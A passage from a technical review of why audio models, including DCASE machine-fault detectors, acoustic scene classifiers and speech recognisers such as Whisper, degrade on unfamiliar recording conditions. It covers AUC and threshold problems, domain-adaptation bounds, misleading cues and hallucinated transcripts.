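Real detectors show the same mismatch. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration* (Mkrtchian, 2026) tests a detector on the 15 machine types of the 2025 challenge. The detector scores a clip by its distance from the most similar healthy clip, using embeddings from the pretrained encoder BEATs. With a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, the false-alarm rates in the two domains differed by 31 percentage points on average. Rescaling the scores for each domain reduced the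 difference to 16 points, but false alarms still averaged about 21%. Mkrtchian attributes the excess over 10% to differences between the training and test recording sessions.

Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, explain why distance-based scores differ between domains. Training tends to pack the embeddings of source clips into compact clusters, while those of clips from conditions it did not cover may be more spread out. There are also 990 reference clips from the source domain but only ten from the target domain, so a healthy target clip's nearest neighbour is usually farther away than a healthy source clip's.

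The mismatch also distorts the challenge's AUC figures, because the formula compares healthy clips from one domain with faulty clips from both. If a fault in the same example added only 0.2 to the score, a faulty clip would outscore a healthy one from the same domain in 76% of pairs. With half the faults from each domain, the challenge's formula would give an AUC of 88% for the source domain and 45% for the target domain, although the detector is equally good in both. The source figure is higher because healthy source clips are also compared with high-scoring target faults, and the target figure is lower because healthy target clips are also compared with low-scoring source faults.

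The toy cars' 37.9% could arise partly in this way. If half the faulty clips come from each domain, the figure is the average of two comparisons, and the AUC for separating healthy from faulty cars within the target domain could be as high as 76%. The published figure does not show how much of the problem is mismatched scores and how much is a failure to recognise the fault. But it is a fair measure of a detector with a single threshold, because either problem would make that detector perform worse.

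MIMII DUE allows a rough comparison because it was made for the 2021 rules, which required a separate evaluation for each domain. The autoencoder's average AUC fell from 66.5% to 60.4% on this dataset, about half the loss on MIMII DG. The scoring method may explain the smaller loss, but the two datasets also differ in their machines and in the changes they cover.

Mkrtchian reports that the organisers of the 2025 challenge found a trade-off among the twenty best teams. Those with a higher AUC in the source domain tended to have a lower one in the target domain, and only four teams beat the baselines in both. Some of this trade-off may come from the AUC formula, since a larger gap between the domains' scores raises one AUC and lowers the other.

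### The 2026 results

The official score is the harmonic mean of all the AUC and partial AUC values, so a high value in one domain offsets a low value in the other less than it would in an ordinary average. For the recorded toy cars, with values of 75.6% and 37.9%, the ordinary average is 56.7% and the harmonic mean is 50.5%.

In the DCASE 2026 results, MERL's winning system used the far microphone as a noise reference and scored 70.2%. The best system from any other team scored 65.5%. The simple autoencoder scored 59.8% and ranked 68th of 175 systems, above every system from 24 of the 52 teams. Much of the added complexity in these systems evidently did not carry over to new machines.

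Scores also varied widely between machines. The autoencoder had an AUC of 77.8% on the blower but 53.2% on the sander, which is close to guessing. The winner reached 88.6% on the blower and 69.5% on the sander. These figures combine the two domains, so they do not show how much of the remaining error comes from changed conditions and how much from noise or from faults that are hard to hear.

Entrants also had to decide whether each clip was normal or faulty, which required a threshold. DCASE published the recall, the share of faults that a system flagged, and the precision, the share of flagged clips that were really faulty. The table gives the range over the five machines for selected systems:

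| System | Rank | Official score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimura (MERL) | 1 | 70.2% | 46–100% | 59–73% |
| Zhou (HFUUDS) | 20 | 62.4% | 10–17% | 63–100% |
| XingWu (MCPX) | 29 | 61.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Autoencoder baseline | 68 | 59.8% | 62–100% | 50–55% |
| Zhang (XJTLU) | 131 | 55.2% | 0–3% | 0–86% |

Half the test clips were faulty, so a recall of 100% with a precision of 50% means a system flagged every clip. XingWu's system and the best systems of three other teams did this on all five machines. Zhang's system flagged almost nothing. Its recall was zero on three machines, but the published recalls appear to be harmonic means over the two domains, so it may have missed every fault in only one of them.

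XingWu's and Zhou's systems had nearly the same official score, but one would sound the alarm constantly and the other would miss more than 80% of faults. The official score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how a system ranks the clips.

Most of these thresholds are poor evidence of what a careful installer could achieve. The organisers left thresholds out of the ranking to avoid rewarding teams that set them by looking at the test scores, so teams had little reason to tune them. Several teams still flagged almost exactly as many clips as there were faults for every machine, which would be very unlikely if they had fixed their thresholds in advance.

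The baseline's result is more informative because its threshold follows a published rule designed to give a false-alarm rate of 10%. The baseline flagged every toothbrush clip, healthy or faulty, and its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 84% of the healthy blower clips. Even the winner, which had an AUC of 88.6% on the blower, caught all the faults there only by also flagging about 65% of the healthy clips.

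The commonly used F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would hide this problem. Flagging every clip as faulty gives an F1 score of 66.7%, higher than the winner's on four of the five machines, but only because half the test clips are faulty. In a factory where one clip in a hundred is faulty, flagging everything would give a precision of 1% and an F1 score of about 2%.

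## Is the recording worse, or is the model unprepared for it?

A model can score lower on new recordings because they contain less of the information the task requires, in which case any model would do worse, or because its training did not prepare it for them. Moving the microphone closer addresses the first cause, and changing the training addresses the second. Where the two can be separated in published results, lack of preparation usually accounts for most of the drop in score.

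### Splitting the loss

Separating the two causes requires a second model, trained on the new condition. Suppose a recogniser trained on close speech gets 5% of the words wrong on close speech and 20% in a lecture hall. A similar recogniser, trained on recordings from such halls, gets 12% wrong there. Of the 15 percentage points lost, 7 (from 5% to 12%) remain even with training on such recordings. The other 8 (from 12% to 20%) arise because the first recogniser lacked that training.

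For a fair comparison, both models need equal amounts of training data and the same test recordings. The usual comparison tests one model in both conditions. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets of images, text and other data, explains why this is not enough. In one of its tasks, a model trained on photographs of European fields has to find heads of wheat in photographs of North American fields. If the wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would score lower.

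There is seldom enough data from the new condition to train a model on it alone, so *WILDS* often uses a model trained on a mixture of both conditions instead. On the same wheat photographs, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained without the new regions scored 49.6%, so at least 13.7 points of the drop were due to not training on those regions. The true figure could be higher, because a mixed model has to fit both conditions and may do worse than one trained only on the new condition.

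Without a matched or mixed model, a good result on the same recordings by any other system, or by a person, still shows that the recordings contain the necessary information. A poor result is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since the other system or person may be unprepared too.

### A theoretical limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as "tram" or "not tram":

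target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The source error is the model's error rate under the conditions it trained on. The distance measures how differently models of the same kind can behave in the two domains. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of source clips and some fraction of target clips, and the distance is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model of that kind can achieve.

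The proof has three steps. First, the model's target error is at most the best joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target clips. Second, this disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source clips by at most half the distance. Third, their disagreement rate on source clips is at most the sum of their source errors.

A large λ means that no single model does well in both domains. Ruined recordings are one possible reason, but λ can also be large when each domain is easy on its own. For example, a 1,250-hertz tone may be normal for a fast motor and a sign of a fault in a slow one. A separate detector for each motor could be right, but a single detector that can't tell the speed must be wrong about one of them. If λ is small and the distance is large, a model that suits both domains exists, but training on the source alone may not find it.

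*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly splits a drop in performance into three parts, each with a different cause: more of the hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between input and correct answer, and examples that were rare or absent in training. The motor's tone belongs to the second part.

The limit is far too loose to predict a score. To estimate the distance, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which domain an example comes from. If such a classifier identifies the microphone correctly in 90% of clips from each domain, half the distance is at least 80%. For a tram detector with 10% source error and a λ of 6%, the limit on the target error is at least 96%, though random guessing would give an error of 50%. The distance depends on the pair of models whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains,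 so it can be large even if the microphone affects only a frequency band that the tram detector hardly uses.

λ is a further difficulty, because measuring it takes labelled target recordings. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt a source model. In their own experiments, on product reviews, they ignored λ as negligible and warned that the calculated values were not numerical stand-ins for the true error. The estimated distance did rise and fall with the actual loss.

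The complete theorem also has a term for the error in estimating the distance from a limited sample:

4 × √((2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled clips from each domain, d measures the flexibility of the models, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The small baseline network in the 2025 scene challenge has 61,148 parameters. Even if d were no larger than that, with 34,900 clips from each domain this term would be about 25, which would add 2,500 percentage points to the limit on the error rate.

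Later theory has only partly helped. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 such limits and found that none of the original papers had fully calculated one. They adapted four for neural networks and tested them on images of digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 100% until they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation, which brought some of them close to the true error. The tightest limit that could be calculated from observed data assumes that every input possible in the target domain could also occur in the source domain. Phone audio breaks this assumption if all the training recordings have sound above 4,000 hertz.

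### Scene classifiers on other microphones

The TAU recordings allow a rough version of the mixed comparison for acoustic scenes. Dileep, Singh and colleagues trained the PaSST network only on device A, while the 2025 challenge entrants also had training clips from the five other devices on which PaSST was tested. All results below are for one-second clips.

| Model | Training devices | Accuracy on A | Average on B, C and S1 to S3 |
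|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST | A | 70.5% | 37.9% |
| 2025 winner | A, B, C, S1 to S3 | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| 2025 baseline | A, B, C, S1 to S3 | 64.8% | 53.5% |

PaSST's accuracy was 33 points lower on the other devices than on A. The winner, which was almost equally accurate on A, lost 8 points, and the baseline lost 11. Both had been trained on the other devices, so by this estimate between a quarter and a third of PaSST's loss would remain after such training, and the rest comes from lack of preparation. These proportions are approximate because the networks, training methods and test clips differ. They may also overstate how much worse the recordings are, because the entrants had about 13 times as many clips from A as from each of the others. Having one training set cover six devices probably matters less, since Schmid and colleagues gained only 1.7 points on the known devices by training the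 baseline further on each one.

The winner's gap of 7.9 points between known and new devices is a less suitable measure because the two groups contain different kinds of device. Among simulated devices alone, the gap is about 3 points, so more than half of the 7.9 points reflects which devices the organisers put in each group.

Even the remaining 3 points may not measure unfamiliarity alone, because the winner had a specialised model for each known device. In DCASE's published scores, the three teams that used one model for all devices had gaps of 2.2, 0.5 and −0.1 points between known and new simulated devices. The winner's accuracy also varied by almost 5 points among the four new simulated devices. No entrant trained on those four, so the scores do not show whether they are slightly easier or harder than the known ones, and a small gap could hide a larger effect in either direction. The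 comparison also gives no information about real microphones, because every simulated recording started as a recording from device A.

On the GoPro, the winner scored 47.5%, 16.6 points below its average on known devices. Another team reached 53.0% on the same clips, also without any GoPro training data, so at least 5.5 points of that gap did not come from the recordings. The evidence from 2019 is stronger. That year's runner-up scored 26.6 points higher on the GoPro than the winner, so the recordings contained far more usable information than the winner used.

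### People as a reference for scenes

Human accuracy is a poor guide to how much information scene recordings contain. In *Assessment of Human and Machine Performance in Acoustic Scene Classification* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2017), 87 people each sorted 30 half-minute clips into 15 types of scene, after a chance to hear labelled examples. They got 54.4% right. The systems in the 2016 DCASE challenge averaged 80.9% on the same collection of test clips, and the best reached 89.7%.

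The listeners were also partly unprepared for the recordings. All the recordings came from Finland, and people who lived there scored 60.4%, compared with 53.0% for the others. People who played all the labelled examples scored 56.8%, compared with 44.7% for those who played half or fewer. A research assistant who had helped make the recordings scored 77.1% on clips he had not recorded.

An older test had the opposite result. In *Acoustic Scene Classification*, Barchiesi, Giannoulis and colleagues (2014) tested listeners on clips from the 2013 challenge, without labelled examples or feedback. Mesaros and colleagues put the listeners' accuracy at 72% and the average for that challenge's systems at 55%. The 2013 systems evidently left much of the information in the clips unused. Neither test compared microphones, so they can't show how much a new device would reduce a human listener's accuracy.

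Some errors would remain however well the model was prepared. The 2016 systems often mistook trains for cafés, partly because some of the train recordings came from a restaurant car. A listener could describe such a clip accurately and still give an answer that doesn't match its label.

### Speech at a distance and over the phone

In one WildASR test, the noise bursts cover no words but still add many errors on conversational speech. Almost all of these errors must therefore come from the recognisers, not the recording.

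For changes that do alter the words, Tay and colleagues use human listeners as a reference. Independent annotators heard WildASR samples in random order, without identifying information, and had an average error rate of 4.7%. Tay and colleagues conclude that the speech is still largely intelligible, but they don't report how many samples the annotators heard, or separate results for each language or condition. WildASR also includes accented speech, children's speech and very short utterances, so the 4.7% doesn't measure how well people understand speech with echo or over a phone line. The researchers had also discarded unintelligible recordings before adding any distortion, which favours a low error rate.

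Nova 2 failed on distant English speech and Qwen2-Audio failed on landline calls, but the other systems coped with the same recordings. GPT-4o Transcribe got 2.9% of the words wrong with the landline codec, compared with 2.8% on the original audio. Evidently, a well-prepared recogniser hardly needs the frequencies that a phone line removes, at least for sentences like these. It may need them more for names and numbers, which it can't predict from the rest of the sentence.

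Three older collections of distant speech show how much recognisers improved while the recordings stayed the same. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give these word error rates:

| Recordings | Original baseline | Stronger recogniser | With several microphones and cleaned-up sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVERB: read sentences at 2 to 3 metres | 49% | 22.2% | 6.1% |
| CHiME-3: read sentences in buses, cafés and streets | 33% | 11.4% | 2.7% |
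| CHiME-5: dinner parties | almost 80% | about 60% | 43.2% |

On REVERB, a stronger recogniser removed 27 of the baseline's 49 points of error, so at least that much of the error was not inherent in the recordings. The improvement cannot all be due to better training for distant speech, because the newer recognisers also had better network designs. The further gain in the last column comes partly from extra information, since several microphones together reveal the direction of a sound, which helps to separate the talker from the noise.

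Sometimes the recording contains useful information that the recogniser never receives. The usual log-mel input leaves out the fine timing of the sound waves, which direction-finding depends on. More training on log-mel spectrograms cannot recover this timing.

Haeb-Umbach and colleagues find that training on artificially distorted speech helps, but most of the studies they review suggest that it is not enough by itself. In 2018, Richey and colleagues tested a recogniser trained partly on speech with artificial echo, and distant microphones in a quiet room still added almost ten points to its error rate. But in 2026, Whisper Large V3 lost only about two points on recordings from the same corpus, though from a different room. The loss that remains after a model has been prepared is therefore an upper estimate of the loss caused by the recording itself, and it can shrink as recognisers improve.

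### Machine sounds

Matched training should be easier for machine monitoring than for speech or scenes, because a detector needs only recordings of healthy machines. The DCASE rules are designed to prevent it by limiting the training data from the target domain to a handful of healthy clips. The official results therefore measure only how well detectors perform without matched training.

But some of the losses are too large for poor recordings to explain. If the target recordings contained no trace of a fault, a detector with comparable scores in both domains would still have an AUC of about 50% or more. The baseline's AUC of 37.9% on the recorded toy cars is 12 points below that, so at least 12 of the 38 points it lost come from the detector. The official alternative scoring method, with the same network, raised the AUC to 53.2%, which accounts for 15 of the lost points.

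When Dohi and colleagues replaced one factory's background noise with another's, the autoencoder's AUC on the slide rail fell to 38.8%. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed the same, so the new recordings were probably about as hard as the old ones. The new noise may have masked the fault more, but that could not push the AUC so far below 50%. When the noise level changed, either harder recordings or an unprepared model could explain the loss on fans.

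Chen, Bondi and Das (2022), in *Learning to Adapt to Domain Shifts with Few-shot Samples*, designed a detector that adapts to the three target clips in each set of the 2021 data. It beat two baselines by around 10%, so the recordings contained useful information that the baselines had not used. The researchers also remark that they found it extremely hard to tell healthy from faulty clips with untrained ears. This was an informal impression, and an experienced mechanic might do better.

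An installer could directly measure how much of the problem comes from worse recordings and how much from an unprepared model by recording about 1,000 healthy clips under the new condition, training a second detector on them, and running both detectors on the same test clips. The test would still need some recordings of faults under that condition, which are the hardest to obtain.

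## What do the models learn from their training data that does not carry over?

Researchers give four main explanations for why a trained model is unprepared for new recordings. The first, that the training data cover some conditions far better than others, has support in all three tasks. The second is that the model relies on details that happened to go with the right answer in training, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The third, that the model fills gaps with likely text, applies only to speech recognition. The fourth is that the network is so large that it memorises its examples, but experiments on network size mostly contradict the idea that large networks generalise worse.

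### Uneven coverage

Training lowers a network's average error over all its clips, so common conditions count for more than rare ones. Suppose a network is trained on 990 source clips and ten target clips, the ratio in DCASE, and a change to the network lowers the error on each source clip by 0.01 but raises it on each target clip by 0.9. The total error falls by 9.9 on the source clips and rises by 9 on the target clips, so training favours the change even if it ruins the detector for the target domain.

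The imbalance can do harm even without training. Detectors such as those in *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings* (2026) measure a clip's distance from healthy reference clips, and these have the same ratio of source to target. If n points are scattered at random in d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, dividing the number of reference clips by 99 multiplies that distance by 99^(1/10), or about 1.58. A healthy target clip would then have an anomaly score about 58% higher than a healthy source clip, even if the encoder represented both domains equally well.

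Experiments that change the balance of training data between domains support the idea that poor coverage causes some of these failures. *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection* describes methods that balance the two domains, or train a separate model for each, as highly effective. But poor coverage doesn't always reduce performance. In experiments by Dohi and colleagues, the autoencoder did better on bearings at speeds with little training data than at speeds with plenty.

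The scene data are uneven too, with 40 hours from device A and three hours from each of the other devices in the 2020 collection. In *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge*, the baseline's accuracy on the development data fell with the amount of training data, from 70.6% on device A to about 50–60% on devices with a little training data and 39–48% on devices with none. This is only a correlation, since recordings from A may also be easier to classify. The 2025 results fit this pattern less well, since that year's baseline did better on S7, which had no training clips, than on S1 and S2, which had some.

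Kawamura and colleagues measured a large loss on Chinese recordings. Their result comes closer to experimental evidence about cities, because each half of the cities served once as familiar and once as new, but the way they split the clips may have exaggerated the loss.

Speech training data has no equally simple ratio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) puts Whisper's training data at 680,000 hours, but that total doesn't show how many hours were recorded across a room or over a phone. The imbalance is clearer among speakers, as Tay and colleagues describe standard speech collections as dominated by working-age adults with fairly standard accents. The best of their seven systems had a WER of 18.2% on English-speaking children, while all seven were below 3% on older English speakers.

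They also generated child-like speech from the same transcripts to check whether artificial voices could replace real children in such tests. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 3.7% on the artificial voices and 21.7% on the real children. Vocabulary can't explain this difference, because the words were the same. But the real recordings also contain hesitations and unstable pronunciation, which might cause errors even in a recogniser trained on speech from many children.

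Results on Chinese speech also suggest that the coverage of the training data matters. On regional accents, Qwen2-Audio got 7.5% of characters wrong, while the other six systems got between 37.9% and 62.5% wrong. It also did best on speech from Chinese children and older speakers. Tay and colleagues suggest that its training data covered Chinese more broadly. Another possibility is that its training data included some of the test recordings, which come from public collections.

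For acoustic conditions, the evidence is experimental, because training on artificially distorted speech helps, as Haeb-Umbach and colleagues found.

### Misleading cues

A network can reduce its training error by using any detail that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to the task. Suppose all the fan recordings in a training set come from one factory hall and all the pump recordings from another. A network trained to tell fans from pumps could do so from the background hum alone. If it did, and its anomaly score measured how poorly a clip fits its expected class, a broken fan in the usual hall would score low, and a healthy fan moved to the other hall would score high.

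A scene classifier's embeddings can reveal which device made a recording. In *Domain Information Control at Inference Time for Acoustic Scene Classification*, Masoudian, Koutini and colleagues (2023) trained PaSST on six of the TAU devices and tested it on those six and three more. They then trained a small additional network, called a probe, to identify the device from PaSST's embeddings. The probe was right 60.7% of the time, averaged over devices. Guessing would be right 11% of the time with nine devices, or 17% with six.

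To test whether this trace does harm, they added layers to PaSST and trained them to keep the scene recognisable while making the device hard to identify. The probe's accuracy fell to 17.9%, but scene accuracy on the unfamiliar devices rose only from 55.1% to 56.2%. Accuracy on familiar devices rose too, and in their published results the gap between familiar and unfamiliar simulated devices narrowed only from 2.2 to 2.0 points at the strongest setting. Either most of the device information in the embeddings was not causing errors, or removing it also removed something useful.

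The training data probably explain why the gain was so small. Every TAU device recorded every scene, so knowing the device helps little in guessing the label. The same is true of cities in TAU, and Masoudian and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they removed only location information.

The city is a far more useful cue in the Chinese scene data, and Sun and colleagues' model came to rely on it when given the city's name as an input. A model that receives only sound probably recognises the city and uses it in the same way, but this has not been established. Removing city information from a model trained on the Chinese data, as Masoudian and colleagues did with TAU, would test this.

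Pretrained encoders also record such details, although not all equally. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that classifiers built on these embeddings are sensitive to which dataset a clip comes from. The room seems to affect the embeddings less than the sound source does. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026) changed one or the other in otherwise identical scenes, and in nearly all encoders the embeddings moved less when the room changed. Even a small movement can cause errors if the sound that matters, such as a faint rattle, moves the embedding less than the room does.

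### Background noise as a label for machines

Many machine-sound detectors are trained on healthy clips to tell machine types or settings apart. The anomaly score of a new clip is its distance from the healthy clips of its class. Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023) argue in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?* that this task teaches a network to ignore background noise. Noise that is similar in every class does not help a classifier, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce the noise along with the machine sound.

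They prove that each training step moves a clip's embedding closer to the centre of its own class and away from the centres of the others. In the simplest version, with one centre per class, the step is proportional to

Σₖ pₖ × (pull towards the right centre + push away from centre k)

The sum is over the incorrect classes, and pₖ is the probability that the network currently gives to class k. Their experiments on the 2022 challenge data support the argument. Maps of which parts of a spectrogram affected the score showed that a network trained on several classes isolated the machine's sound, while one trained only to keep healthy clips close together did not separate it from the noise.

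The same formula shows how the method can fail when each class has its own noise. Suppose there are two classes and the noise alone lets the network reach 99% confidence in the correct class. The wrong class then has a probability of 1%, compared with 50% when the network is guessing, so the training step is 50 times smaller, other things being equal, and does little to make the network learn about the machine itself.

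Since 2023, the challenge data have had only one set of recordings for each machine type, which makes the classification task easier. In the 2024 and 2025 data, some noise conditions occur only with particular machine types, according to *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection*. *Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) notes that with labels this coarse, a network may learn cues such as the noise level instead of subtle signs of a fault.

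Existing experiments show that such detectors depend on noise, but not that they learned to use it as a label. The classification-based detector of Dohi and colleagues did far worse than chance on a slide rail with new factory noise, so its training had not taught it to ignore noise. *Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) adds the sounds of other machines to test clips at seven noise levels, without retraining the detectors. Its two new designs beat an earlier one at every level, so design affects how well a detector works when other sounds are present. A direct test of the shortcut would be to train the same network twice on the same machines, once with the same noise for every machine type and once with different noise for each.

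### Likely text in place of speech

Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into embeddings, and a decoder, which chooses each word based on the sound and the words it has already written. In idealised form:

P(word | sound, earlier words) ∝ P(word | earlier words) × P(sound | word, earlier words)

The first factor on the right is how likely the word is as text, and the second is how well it fits the sound. Suppose that after "thanks for" the next word in the training text is "watching" 60% of the time and "coming" 10%. If the sound fits "coming" 100 times better, "coming" wins by 10 to 0.6. If the recording contains only a hum, the sound fits both words about equally badly and "watching" wins. Whisper doesn't compute the two factors separately, but it can make the same mistake.

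In speech recognition, a hallucination is transcribed text with no basis in the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations in interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, through OpenAI's Whisper service once in April and once in May 2023. They then checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the person had said.

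Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and one of the transcripts added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website.

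The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, because segments from people with aphasia had no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% in the control group. In their regression, going from 15% to 41% without voice raises the estimated odds of invented text by about 28%. But the odds also rise with the number of words spoken. People with aphasia said four fewer words per segment, which almost cancels the effect of their pauses, so pauses alone don't explain the difference between the groups.

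Experiments give stronger evidence that a lack of speech leads to invented text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper Large V3 on 301,317 clips selected to contain no speech. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some outputs were credits for volunteer subtitlers. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts.

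They also added sounds before or after 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The table shows how often they then detected invented or repeated text:

| Length of added sound | Sound kept separate from the speech | Sound also overlaps the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

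Covering the speech with noise made little difference, so the errors did not come from masked words. Pure silence led to invented or repeated text in 17.1% of cases, compared with 21.1% for other sounds. With silence, 67.5% of these outputs contained stock phrases, compared with 21.6% for other sounds. The formula predicts this when the sound carries no information. Silence may also be a misleading cue, since the credits and farewells in video captions probably often appear over silence or music.

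The effect of a more thorough search for probable text also fits this explanation. By default, Whisper's decoder takes the most probable piece of text at each step, but it can instead keep several candidate transcripts and choose the most probable overall. With five candidates instead of one, the rate of invented or repeated text rose from 19.5% to 28.2%, and the share of stock phrases in that text rose from 25% to 53%.

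Clip length affects how often Whisper writes text for non-speech recordings, independently of the kind of sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or repeated the same 200 recordings, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at 30 seconds, the length of the window it processes at once. The 40.3% figure therefore depends on the mixture of clips in the test. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on another set of non-speech recordings.

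Aparin and colleagues also found that the fault does not lie in the decoder alone. A linear classifier could predict from the encoder's output which clips would lead to invented text, and adjusting that output reduced the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%. The encoder's output evidently differed for these clips, but the decoder did not use the difference.

### Is invented text peculiar to Whisper?

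Koenecke and colleagues tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on 187 audio segments chosen because Whisper had invented text in them. None of the other services invented any, and the researchers believed the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, choosing the segments this way favours the other services, and by December 2023 Whisper itself still invented text in only 12 of them.

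Later tests contradict their view. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four recognisers from other developers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise. Tay and colleagues found invented text in the output of all seven of their systems. It appeared in 20.5% to 38.5% of transcripts of English utterances shorter than six words, and in 6.1% to 12.4% of transcripts of English sentences they had cut off partway.

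Tay and colleagues suggest that very short clips contain little sound, so the decoder relies more on its learned probabilities. They also note that developers often remove such clips from the training data, which may add to the problem.

A fault in Whisper could also spread to models trained on its transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026), but the evidence for this is mixed. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. In a wider comparison, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled version of Whisper large-v2 invented text in 11.2% of meeting clips, against 15.8% for the original, but in 29.6% of air traffic control clips, against 19.6%.

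Atwany and colleagues tested 20 speech recognition models on recordings that included meetings, court hearings and medical consultations. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each transcript with the correct one and label whether it contained invented text. On a sample of poor transcripts, its labels matched a person's 60% of the time, while two people's labels matched 71% of the time, so small differences between the models' results mean little.

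Whisper Large V3's transcripts contained invented text for 0.3% of audiobook clips, 10.1% of meeting clips and 15.4% of clips from US Supreme Court hearings. Word error rate (WER) did not track these differences well. It was similar for the court hearings (18.8%) and medical consultations (19.2%), but only 4.5% of the medical clips had invented text.

Each collection's distance from audiobooks, measured by comparing the models' average internal activations on the two, correlated strongly with the rise in invented text (0.91). But it correlated almost as strongly with the rise in word error rate, and the collections differ in vocabulary and speaking style as well as sound. The correlation shows that invented text increases on unfamiliar recordings, but not what about those recordings causes the increase.

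Atwany and colleagues found that Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which use only an encoder, tended to produce less invented text relative to their other errors than models with a text-generating decoder. They did not always produce less in total. On meetings, Wav2Vec 2.0 produced invented text in 22.7% of clips, more than twice Whisper Large V3's rate. Since Wav2Vec 2.0 also got 53% of the words wrong, GPT-4o mini may have counted some badly garbled transcripts as inventions.

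### Excess capacity

A large network can memorise its training clips and the peculiarities of the recording device. In 2021, Koutini and colleagues tested whether size harms accuracy on new devices. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the spectrogram, only on recordings from device A. Their smallest network, with 32 channels (parallel filters) in its first layers, could fit 99.99% of the training labels, and 85.5% when the labels were assigned at random. With 64 channels, the network had enough capacity to memorise all the random labels.

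Widening the network from 32 to 512 channels raised accuracy on new devices by 10%, so excess capacity was not the problem. On the familiar device A, widths above 128 made almost no difference, so testing only on that device would have missed most of the benefit.

Koutini and colleagues then deleted connections from the wide networks until they had no more parameters than the 64-channel network. Width still helped, although the gains shrank at the largest widths when the deletions were random. When they instead removed the weakest connections during training, the widest network lost very little accuracy on new devices, even with 98.4% of its connections gone. The benefit evidently came more from width than from the number of parameters.

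Adding layers, by contrast, reduced accuracy both on new devices and on device A. Koutini and colleagues attribute this to the receptive field, the area of the spectrogram that can affect a single output, which grows with each layer of ordinary filters. Extra layers that did not enlarge this area helped a little on device A but not on new devices. The shape of a network therefore matters more than its total size. Small networks also lose accuracy on other devices, and the two-layer network of Dileep, Sharma and Rajan lost more than half.

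Scene networks do fit their training clips too closely in another sense. In *Deep Within-Class Covariance Analysis for Robust Audio Representation Learning*, Eghbal-zadeh, Dorfer and Widmer (2017) found that the variance of each scene's embeddings, along the direction of greatest spread, was about ten times larger for new clips than for training clips. This held for both the 2016 challenge data, whose test clips came from the same round of recording as the training clips, and the 2017 data, whose test clips were recorded later and in other places.

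A wide spread puts more clips near the boundary with another scene, where a further shift can push them across. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added a layer that reduces the spread, accuracy rose by about 6 points on the 2017 test but did not change on the 2016 test. Fitting the training clips closely therefore seems to do the most harm when conditions also change.

In speech recognition, larger models generally do better under changed conditions. Atwany and colleagues compared 14 models from the Whisper family, with 39 million to 1.5 billion parameters. WER and invented text both fell with size, though the improvement levelled off among the larger models. Recordings without speech may be an exception. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper small produced text for 72.6% of these recordings and Large V3 for 86.9%. The two models also differ in their training data, so size may not be the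 reason.

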